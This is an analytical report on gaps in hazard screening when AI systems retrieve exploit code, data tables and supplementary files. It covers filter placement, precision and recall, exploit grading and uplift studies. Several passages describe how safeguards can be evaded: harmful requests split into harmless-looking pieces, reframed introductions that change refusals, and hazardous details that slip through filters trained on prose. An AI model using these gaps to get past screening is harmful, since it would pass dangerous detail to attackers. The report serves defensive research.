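# Exploit code, data tables and supplementary files as gaps in hazard screening for AI retrieval

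## How files found by search reach a model, and where they can be screened

Hazard screening for AI retrieval is the automatic checking of outside documents that a language model reads while it prepares an answer. Retrieval fetches these documents by search, download or tool call (a request from the model to another program) and places them in the model's context, the text available to it when it writes. A hazard filter is any automatic check that decides whether a document or passage is too dangerous to pass on. Besides prose, search returns source code, data tables and supplementary files, which are the spreadsheets, scripts and archives that researchers publish alongside a paper but outside its main text. A filter trained mainly on prose may misclassify those files, so a dangerous detail that it would have caught in a paragraph could reach the model through a spreadsheet.

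### Why reading matters when training has left something out

Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, distinguish a model's parametric memory, the knowledge that training fixes in its weights, from its working memory, which is its context. Developers can make parametric memory safer by removing documents on dangerous topics before training, or by trying to suppress the knowledge afterwards, a technique known as unlearning. Removing documents from the training data does not affect working memory. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats, and the models could still use such information when it appeared in their context. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, compares the test in its plain-language account,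 also titled *Deep Ignorance*, to retrieval that always finds the right page, with nothing noisy or misleading around it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a document it was not trained on, but not how often a real search would find one.

Uplift is what a model adds beyond what a person could already do unaided. O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a model with web search probably provides little uplift, because anyone who has one can also search the web without it. This objection seems strongest for a clearly written article. It is weaker for a script or a forty-column table, which a layperson can easily download but not understand.

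### From query to answer

In a harmless case, a user asks an assistant how a hobbyists' weather-station project corrects its humidity readings. A web page describes the project in general terms, a Python script contains the correction formula, and a spreadsheet contains the calibration measurements.

The model first turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine matches each query against its index, a catalogue prepared in advance, and returns addresses with short extracts. The model then chooses what to fetch. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a hosted tool that lets the model open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained. Anthropic's system then retrieves the full text and extracts the words from any PDF. The Chinese edition of *Web fetch tool* lists text and PDF as the only types the tool accepts, so the tool would not accept the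 weather project's spreadsheet if it is an Excel workbook, but would presumably accept the script as plain text. An agent with its own command line does not have this limit and can download the workbook and open it with a few lines of code.

Parsing turns the retrieved files into plain text. It strips the markup from web pages and serialises tables, converting their rows and columns into a line of text that a language model can read. The system then cuts long texts into chunks small enough to index, rank and insert one at a time, and where the cuts fall matters a good deal for code.

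Ranking puts the chunks in order of likely relevance. A lexical ranker scores a chunk by the words it shares with the query. A semantic ranker compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. If the script stores its correction in a variable called `humidity_offset`, a lexical ranker will find that line when the query uses the same name, and a semantic ranker may find it when the query contains "moisture correction". Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises running both and merging the lists by position, because the raw scores have no common scale. A chunk at position *r* in a list earns 1/(*c* + *r*) from that list, where *c* is a fixed constant, and the system adds up the contributions. It then keeps only the top few chunks, and the rest never reach the model.

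Screening can happen between ranking and insertion. In NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit for adding checks to AI applications, a retrieval check can reject a chunk or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Other selection steps at this stage are unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* describes a system in which the model writes and runs code that trims search results before they enter the context. That code selects for relevance, so it would keep a hazardous passage that answers the question well.

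Whatever passes goes into the context, and the model writes its answer, though it may not use everything it was given. Jarmak tested a retrieval tool on 370 tasks in very large codebases. With the tool, at least one needed file turned up in 56% of tasks, up from 33%, but the average score for the finished work rose by only 0.035. Those were ordinary software tasks, and a single hazardous table might need much less work after retrieval than a code change does. A dangerous file in context is an exposure, but several more steps must succeed before it leads to a dangerous answer.

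### Agents that open the files themselves

Many coding agents skip the chunking and ranking steps of indexed search. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop until it judges the task complete. A coding agent can clone a repository, copying the whole project to the machine it works on, and then explore it with file commands such as `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given string. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent searches for a keyword, inspects the matching snippets, refines its guess and searches again. The language model itself separates relevant matches from irrelevant ones, so it has already read any match it discards.

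Unlike indexed search, direct file search has no indexing step at which a screener could check the collection in advance. The files may also have changed since they last passed a check. The agent reads them in their native form, sometimes whole and sometimes as scattered lines.

Some designs also keep part of the text out of the main context. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared search results that went straight into the context with results written to a file, which the agent had to open or search later. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues studied agents that hand exploration to a sub-agent, which reads the raw material in its own context and returns a condensed result. A monitor for such a system has to cover the sub-agent's context as well as the main conversation.

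It is not clear which approach will prevail. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested both kinds of system on questions about whole Python repositories. Indexed search answered 65.2% correctly, against 46.2% for an agent with a sub-agent, and cost less than half as much per correct answer. They traced 41.8% of the agent system's failures to the hand-off between the two agents. Sen and colleagues got a different ordering on 116 questions about long conversations. Keyword search beat embedding search in all ten pairings of model and software when results were delivered straight into context, but embedding search won five of the ten when results went to a file. The two studies used different material and compared different things, so they do not really contradict each other. Both kinds of tool are widely used, so screening has to work for both.

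### Four places to put a check

A hazard filter can sit at four points along this path.

| Screening point | Text it judges | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| During indexing | Whole files, before anyone asks a question | The user, the question, anything outside the index |
| On each fetched document | One file, chunk or tool result | Usually the question and the other files |
| On the whole conversation | The request, the retrieved text in context and the answer so far | Text that stays on disk or in another agent's context |
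| On the output | The finished answer | The file behind it and the question that prompted it |

A check during indexing can be slow because no user is waiting. As Jarmak points out, a search of the collection cannot return a file that an indexing rule left out. The check can also support access control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let its model consult a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses) only when serving users the company trusts. These measures don't help with the open web unless the search company does the filtering.

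The second point, the fetched document, bears most directly on code and data files and is the least settled in commercial products. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks at five stages and notes that those on the user's input and the model's output are the most common. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that the company's standard guardrails inspect the prompt and the response, and that developers have to add their own checkpoint for tool results. Its example code replaces a flagged result with a notice that the system has blocked it. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* offers a check on tool responses, but only for agents and as a preview feature. In one worked example, a developer sets a violence filter on an agent's input and output but configures nothing for tools, so the filter never scans what the tools return. The overview's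 risk categories include hate, violence, self-harm, personal data and several kinds of prompt attack, but none is specifically for exploit code or laboratory data.

Developers can also restrict where documents come from. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts lists of allowed and blocked domains. These lists filter by address, not content, so they are imprecise for a site that hosts millions of unrelated projects.

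The best published evidence is for checks on the whole conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a pair of classifiers, one reading the user's input and one reading the output in isolation, with a single classifier that judges the output together with the input. Recruited attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier, which is less than half the rate. The single classifier used about 50% more compute, which the team later reduced by adding a lighter first stage to decide which exchanges it should see. The attackers were trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result is good evidence about dialogue but weaker evidence about a conversation that contains a thousand-line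 script.

Checking only the output means screening what the model produced from the file, which helps when the file mixes harmful and harmless material and the answer uses only the harmless part. But an agent's work often ends in an action, such as writing a file or running a program. For those cases, AWS recommends also checking the parameters the model passes to a tool before the tool runs.

### Recall, precision and threshold

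Most learned filters give each item a score and act when it reaches a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, first checked their training data against a word list and approved any document with fewer than two listed terms, which was roughly nine in ten. In the full two-stage version of their filter, a classifier then gave each remaining document a probability of being unsafe, and the team excluded those above a preset threshold.

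Recall and precision measure how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of hazardous files that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged files that are hazardous. Suppose a filter screens 1,000 files, of which 20 are hazardous. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 50 files, 16 of them hazardous, so recall is 16/20, or 80%, and precision is 16/50, or 32%. At a threshold of 0.9 it flags only 15 files, 12 of them hazardous, so recall falls to 60% and precision rises to 80%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all screened files that are hazardous. The base rate here is 2%. If it were 0.2%, with 20 hazardous files among 10,000, the filter at 0.5 would still catch 16, but at the same rate of false alarms it would wrongly flag about 346 harmless files, and precision would drop to around 4%.

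Developers often choose the threshold by how many refusals users will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold set on chat may not give the same refusal rate on source code or tables, where the scores may be distributed differently. Product settings also need careful reading. Microsoft describes its "Low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above, but labels it the least restrictive. The label appears to be a mistake, since that setting would block the most.

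Search engineers define the same two words differently. For them, recall is the share of needed documents that appear among the first *k* results. Increasing it brings more useful files to the model and also means the filter has more hazardous files to screen.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating code and data files as a gap in hazard screening has four premises:

1. A model can use what it reads, including facts that its training left out.
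2. Hazardous detail often sits in code and data, and the accompanying prose lacks it.
3. Filters trained on prose misjudge such files.
4. Nothing else, such as code scanners, developers' own monitors or rules on publication, fills the gap.

All four premises have to hold. If the second is false, for example, a filter that reads only the article catches most of the important material, and its weakness on spreadsheets matters little. The premises can also be partly true. A filter that does somewhat worse on code than on prose would support a much milder conclusion than one that fails on code altogether.

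The section on what a model gains from a retrieved exploit or dataset examines the first premise, and the section on when a code file or data table counts as hazardous examines the second. The sections on splitting source code, reading tables and the errors of filters trained on prose examine the third. The sections on code classifiers, developers' monitors and publication rules examine the fourth.

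## When a code file or a data table counts as hazardous

Checking the second premise, that hazardous detail is often in code and data, requires a rule for which files count as hazardous. For code, "hazardous" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Harm to others and harm to whoever runs the code

A proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) is code or input that shows that someone can exploit a known software vulnerability. Security testers use PoCs to find out whether a client's systems are at risk, and often download them from GitHub, a public code-sharing site that does not vet uploaded exploits. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) collected 20,423 distinct GitHub repositories with PoCs for vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2024 and estimated that 508 of them, about 2.5%, probably attack the person who runs them. The security press reported that a fake exploit for a 2022 vulnerability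 carried a backdoor aimed at security analysts.

Code of this kind is trojanised, meaning that it harms its user, whatever else it claims to do. A hazard filter for retrieval is meant to catch code that helps its reader harm other people. A fake exploit may contain no working attack, in which case a model learns nothing dangerous from it. A genuine PoC can be safe to run and still be very useful to an attacker. Some files are hazardous in both senses, since El Yadmani and colleagues also count PoCs that attack both their user and the intended target. An agent that runs a trojanised PoC endangers its operator's machine, but that is a separate problem from retrieving information that could help someone harm others.

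Antivirus software cannot determine which files help an attacker. El Yadmani and colleagues point out that ordinary malware detection would treat every proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) as malicious, because PoCs by their nature do things like opening a remote shell (a command line on someone else's machine). Even telling trojanised PoCs from the rest takes purpose-built tools, which also make errors.

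### What an explanation, an artefact and a parameter value each save

A file that helps its reader harm others does so by saving work, and the kind of work depends on the content. An explanation saves its reader from having to find out how or why something works. A working artefact, such as a script, can be used as it is, which saves writing, debugging and testing. A parameter value, meaning a specific number, setting or identifier that a procedure needs, saves measurement or trial and error.

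In the weather-station project, the web page is the explanation, the script is the artefact, and the spreadsheet holds the parameter values, which someone may have spent weeks measuring against a reference instrument. A competent programmer with only the web page could write the script in an afternoon but would still have to take the measurements.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line for software flaws in *CyberDualEval*, whose benchmark splits each of 430 tasks into security analysis, PoC and exploit. For a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, an analysis explains that poor error handling can make the program write outside its allotted memory. A PoC makes PHP crash, while an exploit gives the attacker a remote shell on the server. The team warns that public repositories use "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a file's label is weak evidence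 of what it contains.

PoCs themselves vary a great deal, and Saebo and colleagues grade them on four levels:

| Level | What the PoC provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and that an input can reach it |
| 2 | An effect that the attacker controls, but too limited to achieve the attack's goal |
| 3 | A general, reusable capability, such as writing to any memory address |
| 4 | The unauthorised result itself, or something that needs only a trivial substitution to produce it |

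To test the scale, two AI models built exploits with and without a working PoC. At level 3, the PoC raised successes from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 11 to 18 for MiMo V2.6 Pro. At level 4, successes rose from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks and from 21 to 26, respectively. A level 4 PoC is almost an exploit by definition, so those gains mostly confirm that the labels make sense. The level 3 gains are better evidence that a PoC saves work, although 24 tasks is a small sample. Both models also used far fewer tokens with a PoC at these levels, so it saved effort even where they could have succeeded without it.

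Parameter values can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes a test in which the model had to reverse-engineer a server program and then break into the server. Earlier models succeeded only when the testers gave them the memory addresses that the attack required, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. How much a parameter value helps therefore depends on who receives it.

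Whether a file is hazardous also depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. In December 2021, that would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so Anthropic scores the same output as no gain.

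A file is hazardous when it would save its reader a large part of the work remaining to seriously harm others, compared with what that reader could easily get elsewhere. Hazard is therefore a matter of degree, and a file can become less hazardous over time even if nobody edits it.

### Four awkward files

A scanner for an old vulnerability checks whether a machine still runs the flawed software. It is a working artefact that saves an attacker the search for targets. It adds almost nothing if ordinary commercial scanners already do the same job, and in that case it does not count as hazardous. The exception is a scanner that tests for the flaw by exploiting it, because its exploit code may be a level 3 or level 4 PoC. The vulnerability's age is a poor guide to how hazardous the code is. El Yadmani and colleagues note that attackers still widely exploit some of the older flaws with the most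 public PoCs.

Regression tests are harder to classify. When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test that feeds the program the input that used to break it and confirms that the input no longer does damage. That input is a PoC. Saebo and colleagues check PoCs similarly, running each one against a vulnerable and a patched version and accepting it only if the defect appears in the vulnerable version alone. For many memory flaws, the input only causes a crash, which is level 1. For a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a server, the shortest demonstration may become a level 4 attack if someone replaces its harmless command. Both kinds of test could be in the same folder under similar names. Blocking the whole folder would stop coding assistants from reading the tests of software they maintain, but allowing all of it would let the occasional usable attack through.

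Malware-detection rules often contain character strings copied from real malware, so that a scanner can recognise other copies. The strings look alarming, but they are fragments that nobody can run, and they explain little about how the malware works, so as an artefact the rule saves an attacker almost no work. The rule does have some value as a set of parameters, because malware developers can see from it which strings to change. In one of OpenAI's attack simulations, for example, the model has to find a network's detection rules and use them to avoid detection. Those are the private rules of a particular target, however, whereas a published rule is available to everyone, and defenders lose more than attackers if a filter removes it.

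The spreadsheet with neutral column names is the most difficult of the four. Suppose the weather project's file has columns headed `id`, `t`, `rh` and `d`. It looks like a plain grid of numbers until the article explains that `d` is the correction for each sensor, which makes the table the most laborious part of the project. If the subject were dangerous, the table would be hazardous only in combination with the article, and a filter that read the table alone would find no sign of the hazard. Attackers create a similar problem when they split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and lists it as an under-studied remaining risk of GPT-5.3-Codex. The split between a research paper and its supplementary files is usually innocent, because journals publish the data separately.

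The definition is therefore enough to classify the scanner and the detection rule. The regression test's classification depends on what the input does, and the spreadsheet's depends on a different document.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI sort cyber use

AI developers have had to set their own boundaries. Anthropic trains safety classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish four categories of cyber use. Prohibited use includes ransomware, sabotage of physical systems and malware development. High-risk dual use covers routine security work that imitates an attack, such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break in. Low-risk dual use is more defensive and includes searching for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign use covers secure coding, patching, log analysis and general education.

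OpenAI describes three main categories. Low-risk dual-use behaviour has a legitimate or educational purpose but could plausibly support an attack. High-risk dual-use behaviour involves complex exploitation, large-scale scanning or the use of attack tools against well-defended systems, but not destructive acts. Harmful actions include executable malware, credential theft and chained exploitation (combining several flaws in one attack) on other people's systems.

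The two schemes treat three common activities as follows.

| Activity | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | High-risk dual use | High-risk dual use if complex; harmful action if it chains exploits against other people's systems |
| Malware analysis | Reverse engineering is benign; writing, improving or debugging malware is prohibited | Reverse engineering is among the uses that a vetted-access programme supports; executable malware is a harmful action |
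| Historical vulnerabilities | Asking about them is benign | Not named; educational questions would presumably be low-risk dual use |

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to agreeing on exploit development, but they handled it differently in practice. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block it, whereas OpenAI at first gave logged-in users its high-risk capabilities by default, under monitoring. OpenAI has since become stricter. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. The two companies differ more on malware analysis. Anthropic considers a block on reverse engineering a probable false alarm, while OpenAI lists the same work under a programme for verified users.

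Neither scheme transfers easily to files, because both mainly classify activities. Under Anthropic's scheme, asking a model to explain how a piece of malware works is benign, but asking it to improve the same source code is prohibited. Anthropic's test for high-risk dual use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", which a filter cannot determine from a fetched document alone. Both schemes also cover only cybersecurity, so they have no class for a laboratory spreadsheet.

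### What 6,675 labelled prompts show about labelling files

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) tested whether labellers can at least separate code from explanation. They gathered 6,675 prompts from eight public collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse to produce malicious code. Five language models from five vendors labelled each prompt, using the same instructions and eight worked examples. They answered CODE if the prompt asked for something that could run and KNOWLEDGE if it asked for information in ordinary language. A prompt received a label when at least three models agreed, which gave 4,748 code prompts, 1,923 knowledge prompts and 4 with no majority.

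Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of judges agrees beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the average share of judge pairs that agree on an item, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if the judges assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Young and Moody computed kappa for the 6,552 prompts on which all five judges gave a valid label. For the other 123, a content filter at one judge's provider blocked the prompt. Pairs agreed 90.4% of the time. About 70% of the labels were CODE, so chance alone would produce roughly 59% agreement. The resulting kappa is 0.767, which is conventionally called substantial agreement.

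An earlier panel of five commercial models had also labelled 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels, which had no judge in common, chose the same label 94.45% of the time. This is good evidence that language models can reliably tell a request for code from a request for information. It is weaker evidence that people would draw the line in the same place, since Young and Moody did not compare the labels with human ones. Both panels also used identical instructions, which may account for part of the agreement.

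Labelling files differs from labelling prompts. A prompt usually contains an explicit request ("write a script that..."), while a file has to be judged by its contents. The prompts came from collections built to test refusal of malicious-code requests, so judges only had to decide what form the answer would take, not whether an item was dangerous. There are also only two labels, and neither is specific to parameter values. As the instructions are worded, a table of measurements would be labelled KNOWLEDGE, like an encyclopaedia article.

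Files that mix code and prose would also be hard to classify. The judges split three to two on a request to develop a "method" for disguising what a program does, because a method could be code or a description of code. Repositories routinely contain both. El Yadmani and colleagues found that some PoC repositories give the details only in the README, a project's introductory text file. This somewhat weakens the second premise, because a filter trained on prose would have a fair chance of classifying those details correctly.

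Agreement is much lower on how dangerous code is. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts, who averaged over five years' experience, rate each PoC task on the four-level scale by what a minimal correct PoC would give an attacker. Pairs of experts chose the same level in 52.5% of cases, and chose levels on the same side of the line between 2 and 3 in 82.4%. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.615. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because they used different scales and different kinds of judge, but it is unsurprising that the experts found it harder to grade an attack than models found it to recognise a request for code.

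Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost all files in a labelled set fall into one class. In four of Young and Moody's eight collections, almost every prompt was CODE. The judges agreed on between 85% and 99% of pairs, yet kappa was slightly below zero because chance agreement was almost total as well. Labelling hazardous files raises the same problem because they are rare. If 2% of files are hazardous and labellers agree on 97% of all files, kappa is only about 0.23. That would not necessarily mean the labelling was careless, but the 97% agreement would not show that labellers could recognise the hazardous files.

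### Whether content alone can settle the question

Many security professionals would object to labelling files at all. They argue that a contracted tester can use a PoC to find weaknesses and a criminal can use the same PoC to attack, so the hazard lies in the user and the purpose. Both developers partly accept this and give verified security professionals wider access, which Anthropic reorganised into three tiers in October 2026. Researchers who classify requests face the same difficulty. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts narrowed 300 candidate requests to 150, keeping only those on which all three agreed. Even so, a third of the final set was classed as ambiguous, meaning that the purpose or authorisation was incomplete and either limited help or a refusal would be reasonable.

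Purpose is hard to rely on, partly because a model generally learns it only from what the user claims. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for the same actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Saebo and colleagues tried several plausible introductions on five models. Three of those models barely changed, one became less willing to help with safe requests, and one refused fewer of the risky ones.

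Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical substance and ignoring its stated intent. They rate each request on five dimensions: how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the work demands, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put a request for a way to start a script automatically on a Windows computer in the same class as a similar request for a Cisco network device, but Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request as riskier, more specialised and less common in legitimate work.

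The last dimension best answers the professionals' objection, because its lowest category is for requests that are extremely rare or have no legitimate use. The example is a script that encrypts the system files of a remote Windows machine. If almost nobody has a good reason to want something, it hardly matters who is asking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* similarly defines prohibited use as activity that is almost always malicious and has little or no legitimate defensive application.

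People can disagree about how much content belongs in that category. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend basing them on collected data. Their experts also disagreed about how much skill certain tasks require. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection, but says it prohibits them because the potential harm is so high. Someone who gave more weight to defenders' needs could reasonably allow some of these techniques.

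The answer is also weaker for files than for requests. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a model to write new ransomware, but malware analysts read existing ransomware as part of their job, and Anthropic counts their reverse engineering as benign. A file can therefore have regular legitimate readers even if almost nobody should be writing what it contains. A filter that sees only the document can estimate how much work the document would save an attacker, and for the worst files that may be enough to justify a block. The block would also keep the file from the analysts, unless a later check can identify them.

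## What a model gains from a retrieved exploit or dataset

Blocking a file also keeps it from legitimate readers, so it is justified only if attackers would gain something when a model reads it. The file may let the model answer a question or finish a task that it would otherwise fail. But screening achieves little unless the model also gives the person using it something they couldn't get by opening the file in a browser.

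### Answering questions with the document in context

The open-book experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is the cleanest test of whether reading makes up for missing training. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models, trained without text on biological threats, with a baseline model trained on all the data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in context.

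The filtered model scored close to random guessing closed-book but near the baseline model's score open-book. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it fell slightly short because the best performance may come from combining what a model reads with what it already knows. One paragraph of text therefore cancelled most of the filtering's effect, at least for questions about that paragraph.

Developers can also make a model worse at using what it reads. The team tried circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, and the models resisted answering even with the abstract in context. This protection failed when the team both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on new examples. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent such tampering, so it might be able to use circuit breaking instead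 of screening files. Circuit breaking would presumably also make the model less useful to biologists.

All 1,000 passages were prose. An abstract gives its finding in a sentence, but a table cell's meaning depends on its column heading, and a script may not include its result. The questions were also multiple choice, which is easier than producing an answer. The biggest limitation for the wider argument is that the abstract had to make each question trivial for a non-expert. Anyone with the abstract would not need the model, so the test can show how much a file helps a model but not how much the model helps a person.

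Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on openly harmful questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer, and gave 346 of them to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered in four conditions: without documents, with a set of documents that included the answering article, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless articles. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers.

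| Model | No documents | Answering article included | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Retrieving the article that contained the answer raised average accuracy from 17% to 66%. Articles that only covered the same topic did not help, and accuracy with them averaged 12%. If this pattern holds for other kinds of file, then when a spreadsheet contains the crucial number and the accompanying article only covers the same subject, a filter that blocks the article and passes the spreadsheet would block the wrong file.

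Some of the wrong answers were refusals rather than reading failures. The same five models scored between 82% and 92% on harmless questions with the answer supplied. Phi-4 scored best on those questions and worst on the harmful ones, so its safety training probably stopped many answers it could have given. Even so, every model answered at least 41% of the harmful questions correctly when it had the article. These are small models, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial ones because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The documents they used were again prose.

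### Exploiting a flaw with and without public material

Researchers can test how much public material helps an AI agent carry out an attack by running the agent with and without it. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks built from critical web application flaws that were listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database in May and June 2024. In the zero-day setting, an agent receives a goal and has to find the flaw itself. In the one-day setting, it also receives the database's short description of the flaw. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight standard attack goals, such as reading data it should not be able to see.

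An agent designed for cybersecurity exercises solved 2.5% of the one-day tasks in five attempts, and a team of agents with suitable tools solved 13%. For the zero-day comparison, *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper about security agents that revise their own instructions, lists success rates on the original benchmark of 10.0% without the description and 12.5% with it, or four and five of 40 tasks. Another pair of figures, apparently for single attempts, is higher without the description (8.0%) than with it (7.0%). *CyberEvolver* also notes that a later audit found problems with the benchmark's validity.

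The description therefore made no measurable difference to these agents, but this is only weak evidence against the first premise. The agents failed about nine tasks in ten, probably because they got stuck at steps that a short description cannot help with. They also date from early 2025, before any of the models whose cyber rules the previous section compared. Because the description is prose, even a large effect would not have shown what a model gains from code.

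Saebo and colleagues' experiment with two much newer models gives better evidence on code. On the level 3 tasks, where a PoC gives a general capability but not the finished attack, a working PoC raised the two models' combined success rate from 52% to 73%, so it made a real difference, but only to a minority of attempts.

A PoC can also save a skilled person time. Zhu and colleagues spent between 5 and 24 person-hours on each flaw, setting up the vulnerable application and reproducing an exploit, and worked from a published PoC where one existed. Part of that time went into building a test copy of the application, which an attacker with a live target might not need.

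An exploit script may be useless against a different target. *CyberEvolver* lets its agents store written playbooks but not finished exploit tools, on the grounds that exploit scripts are usually tied to one program, protocol or configuration. A playbook explains when a technique applies, how it tends to fail and how to check each step, with short pieces of code. The agent loads one into its context only when a task calls for it, which is a small-scale form of retrieval. If exploit scripts are that specific, a model gains most from a single script when it can work out why the script succeeds and adapt it to another target.

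These gains may shrink as models improve. GPT-5.3-Codex already managed without the memory addresses that earlier models had needed, and a model that can derive an exploit from the software itself has less use for a published one. But even a very good model cannot deduce the errors of a particular humidity sensor without measurements. Datasets might therefore remain useful for longer than exploit code, although none of these experiments tested that.

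### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most relevant evidence for laboratory work is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

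Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. In an analysis planned after the trial, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

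So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they saw, they calculate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The safest reading is that mid-2025 models did not make novices dramatically better at this work, though a moderate benefit remains plausible.

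The trial is only indirect evidence about retrieved tables. Both groups could open any public dataset, so it measured how much a model helps someone who already has public material. No group used a model without access to such files, so the trial did not measure how much a dataset helps the model.

Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory spreadsheet that included irrelevant items. Those with models sent in their first requests sooner but asked for the right materials at about the same rate as those without. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong reagents, even though the organisers had given participants the sequences of the parts and the intended products. This suggests that having the right data was not enough. Hong and colleagues add that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis,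 and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Much of the difficulty was in manual technique, which people may learn better from video than from text. Data tables and chatbots teach little of it. Software attacks don't have this obstacle, because an agent can run the code it writes. The small effect in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how much models gain from exploit code.

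### The argument that public files add nothing

A sceptic could accept that models use what they read and still think that screening retrieved files is pointless. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, people can search the web without a model, so an attacker can already get a public file, and a model that passes on its contents gives the attacker nothing new. A filter would also withhold the file from programmers, students and security teams.

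Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its four axes, capability gain, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if an attacker needs expertise to pick out the few outputs that work. If the score is zero, the assessment ends without counting the other axes (how many kinds of attack the jailbreak covers, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it).

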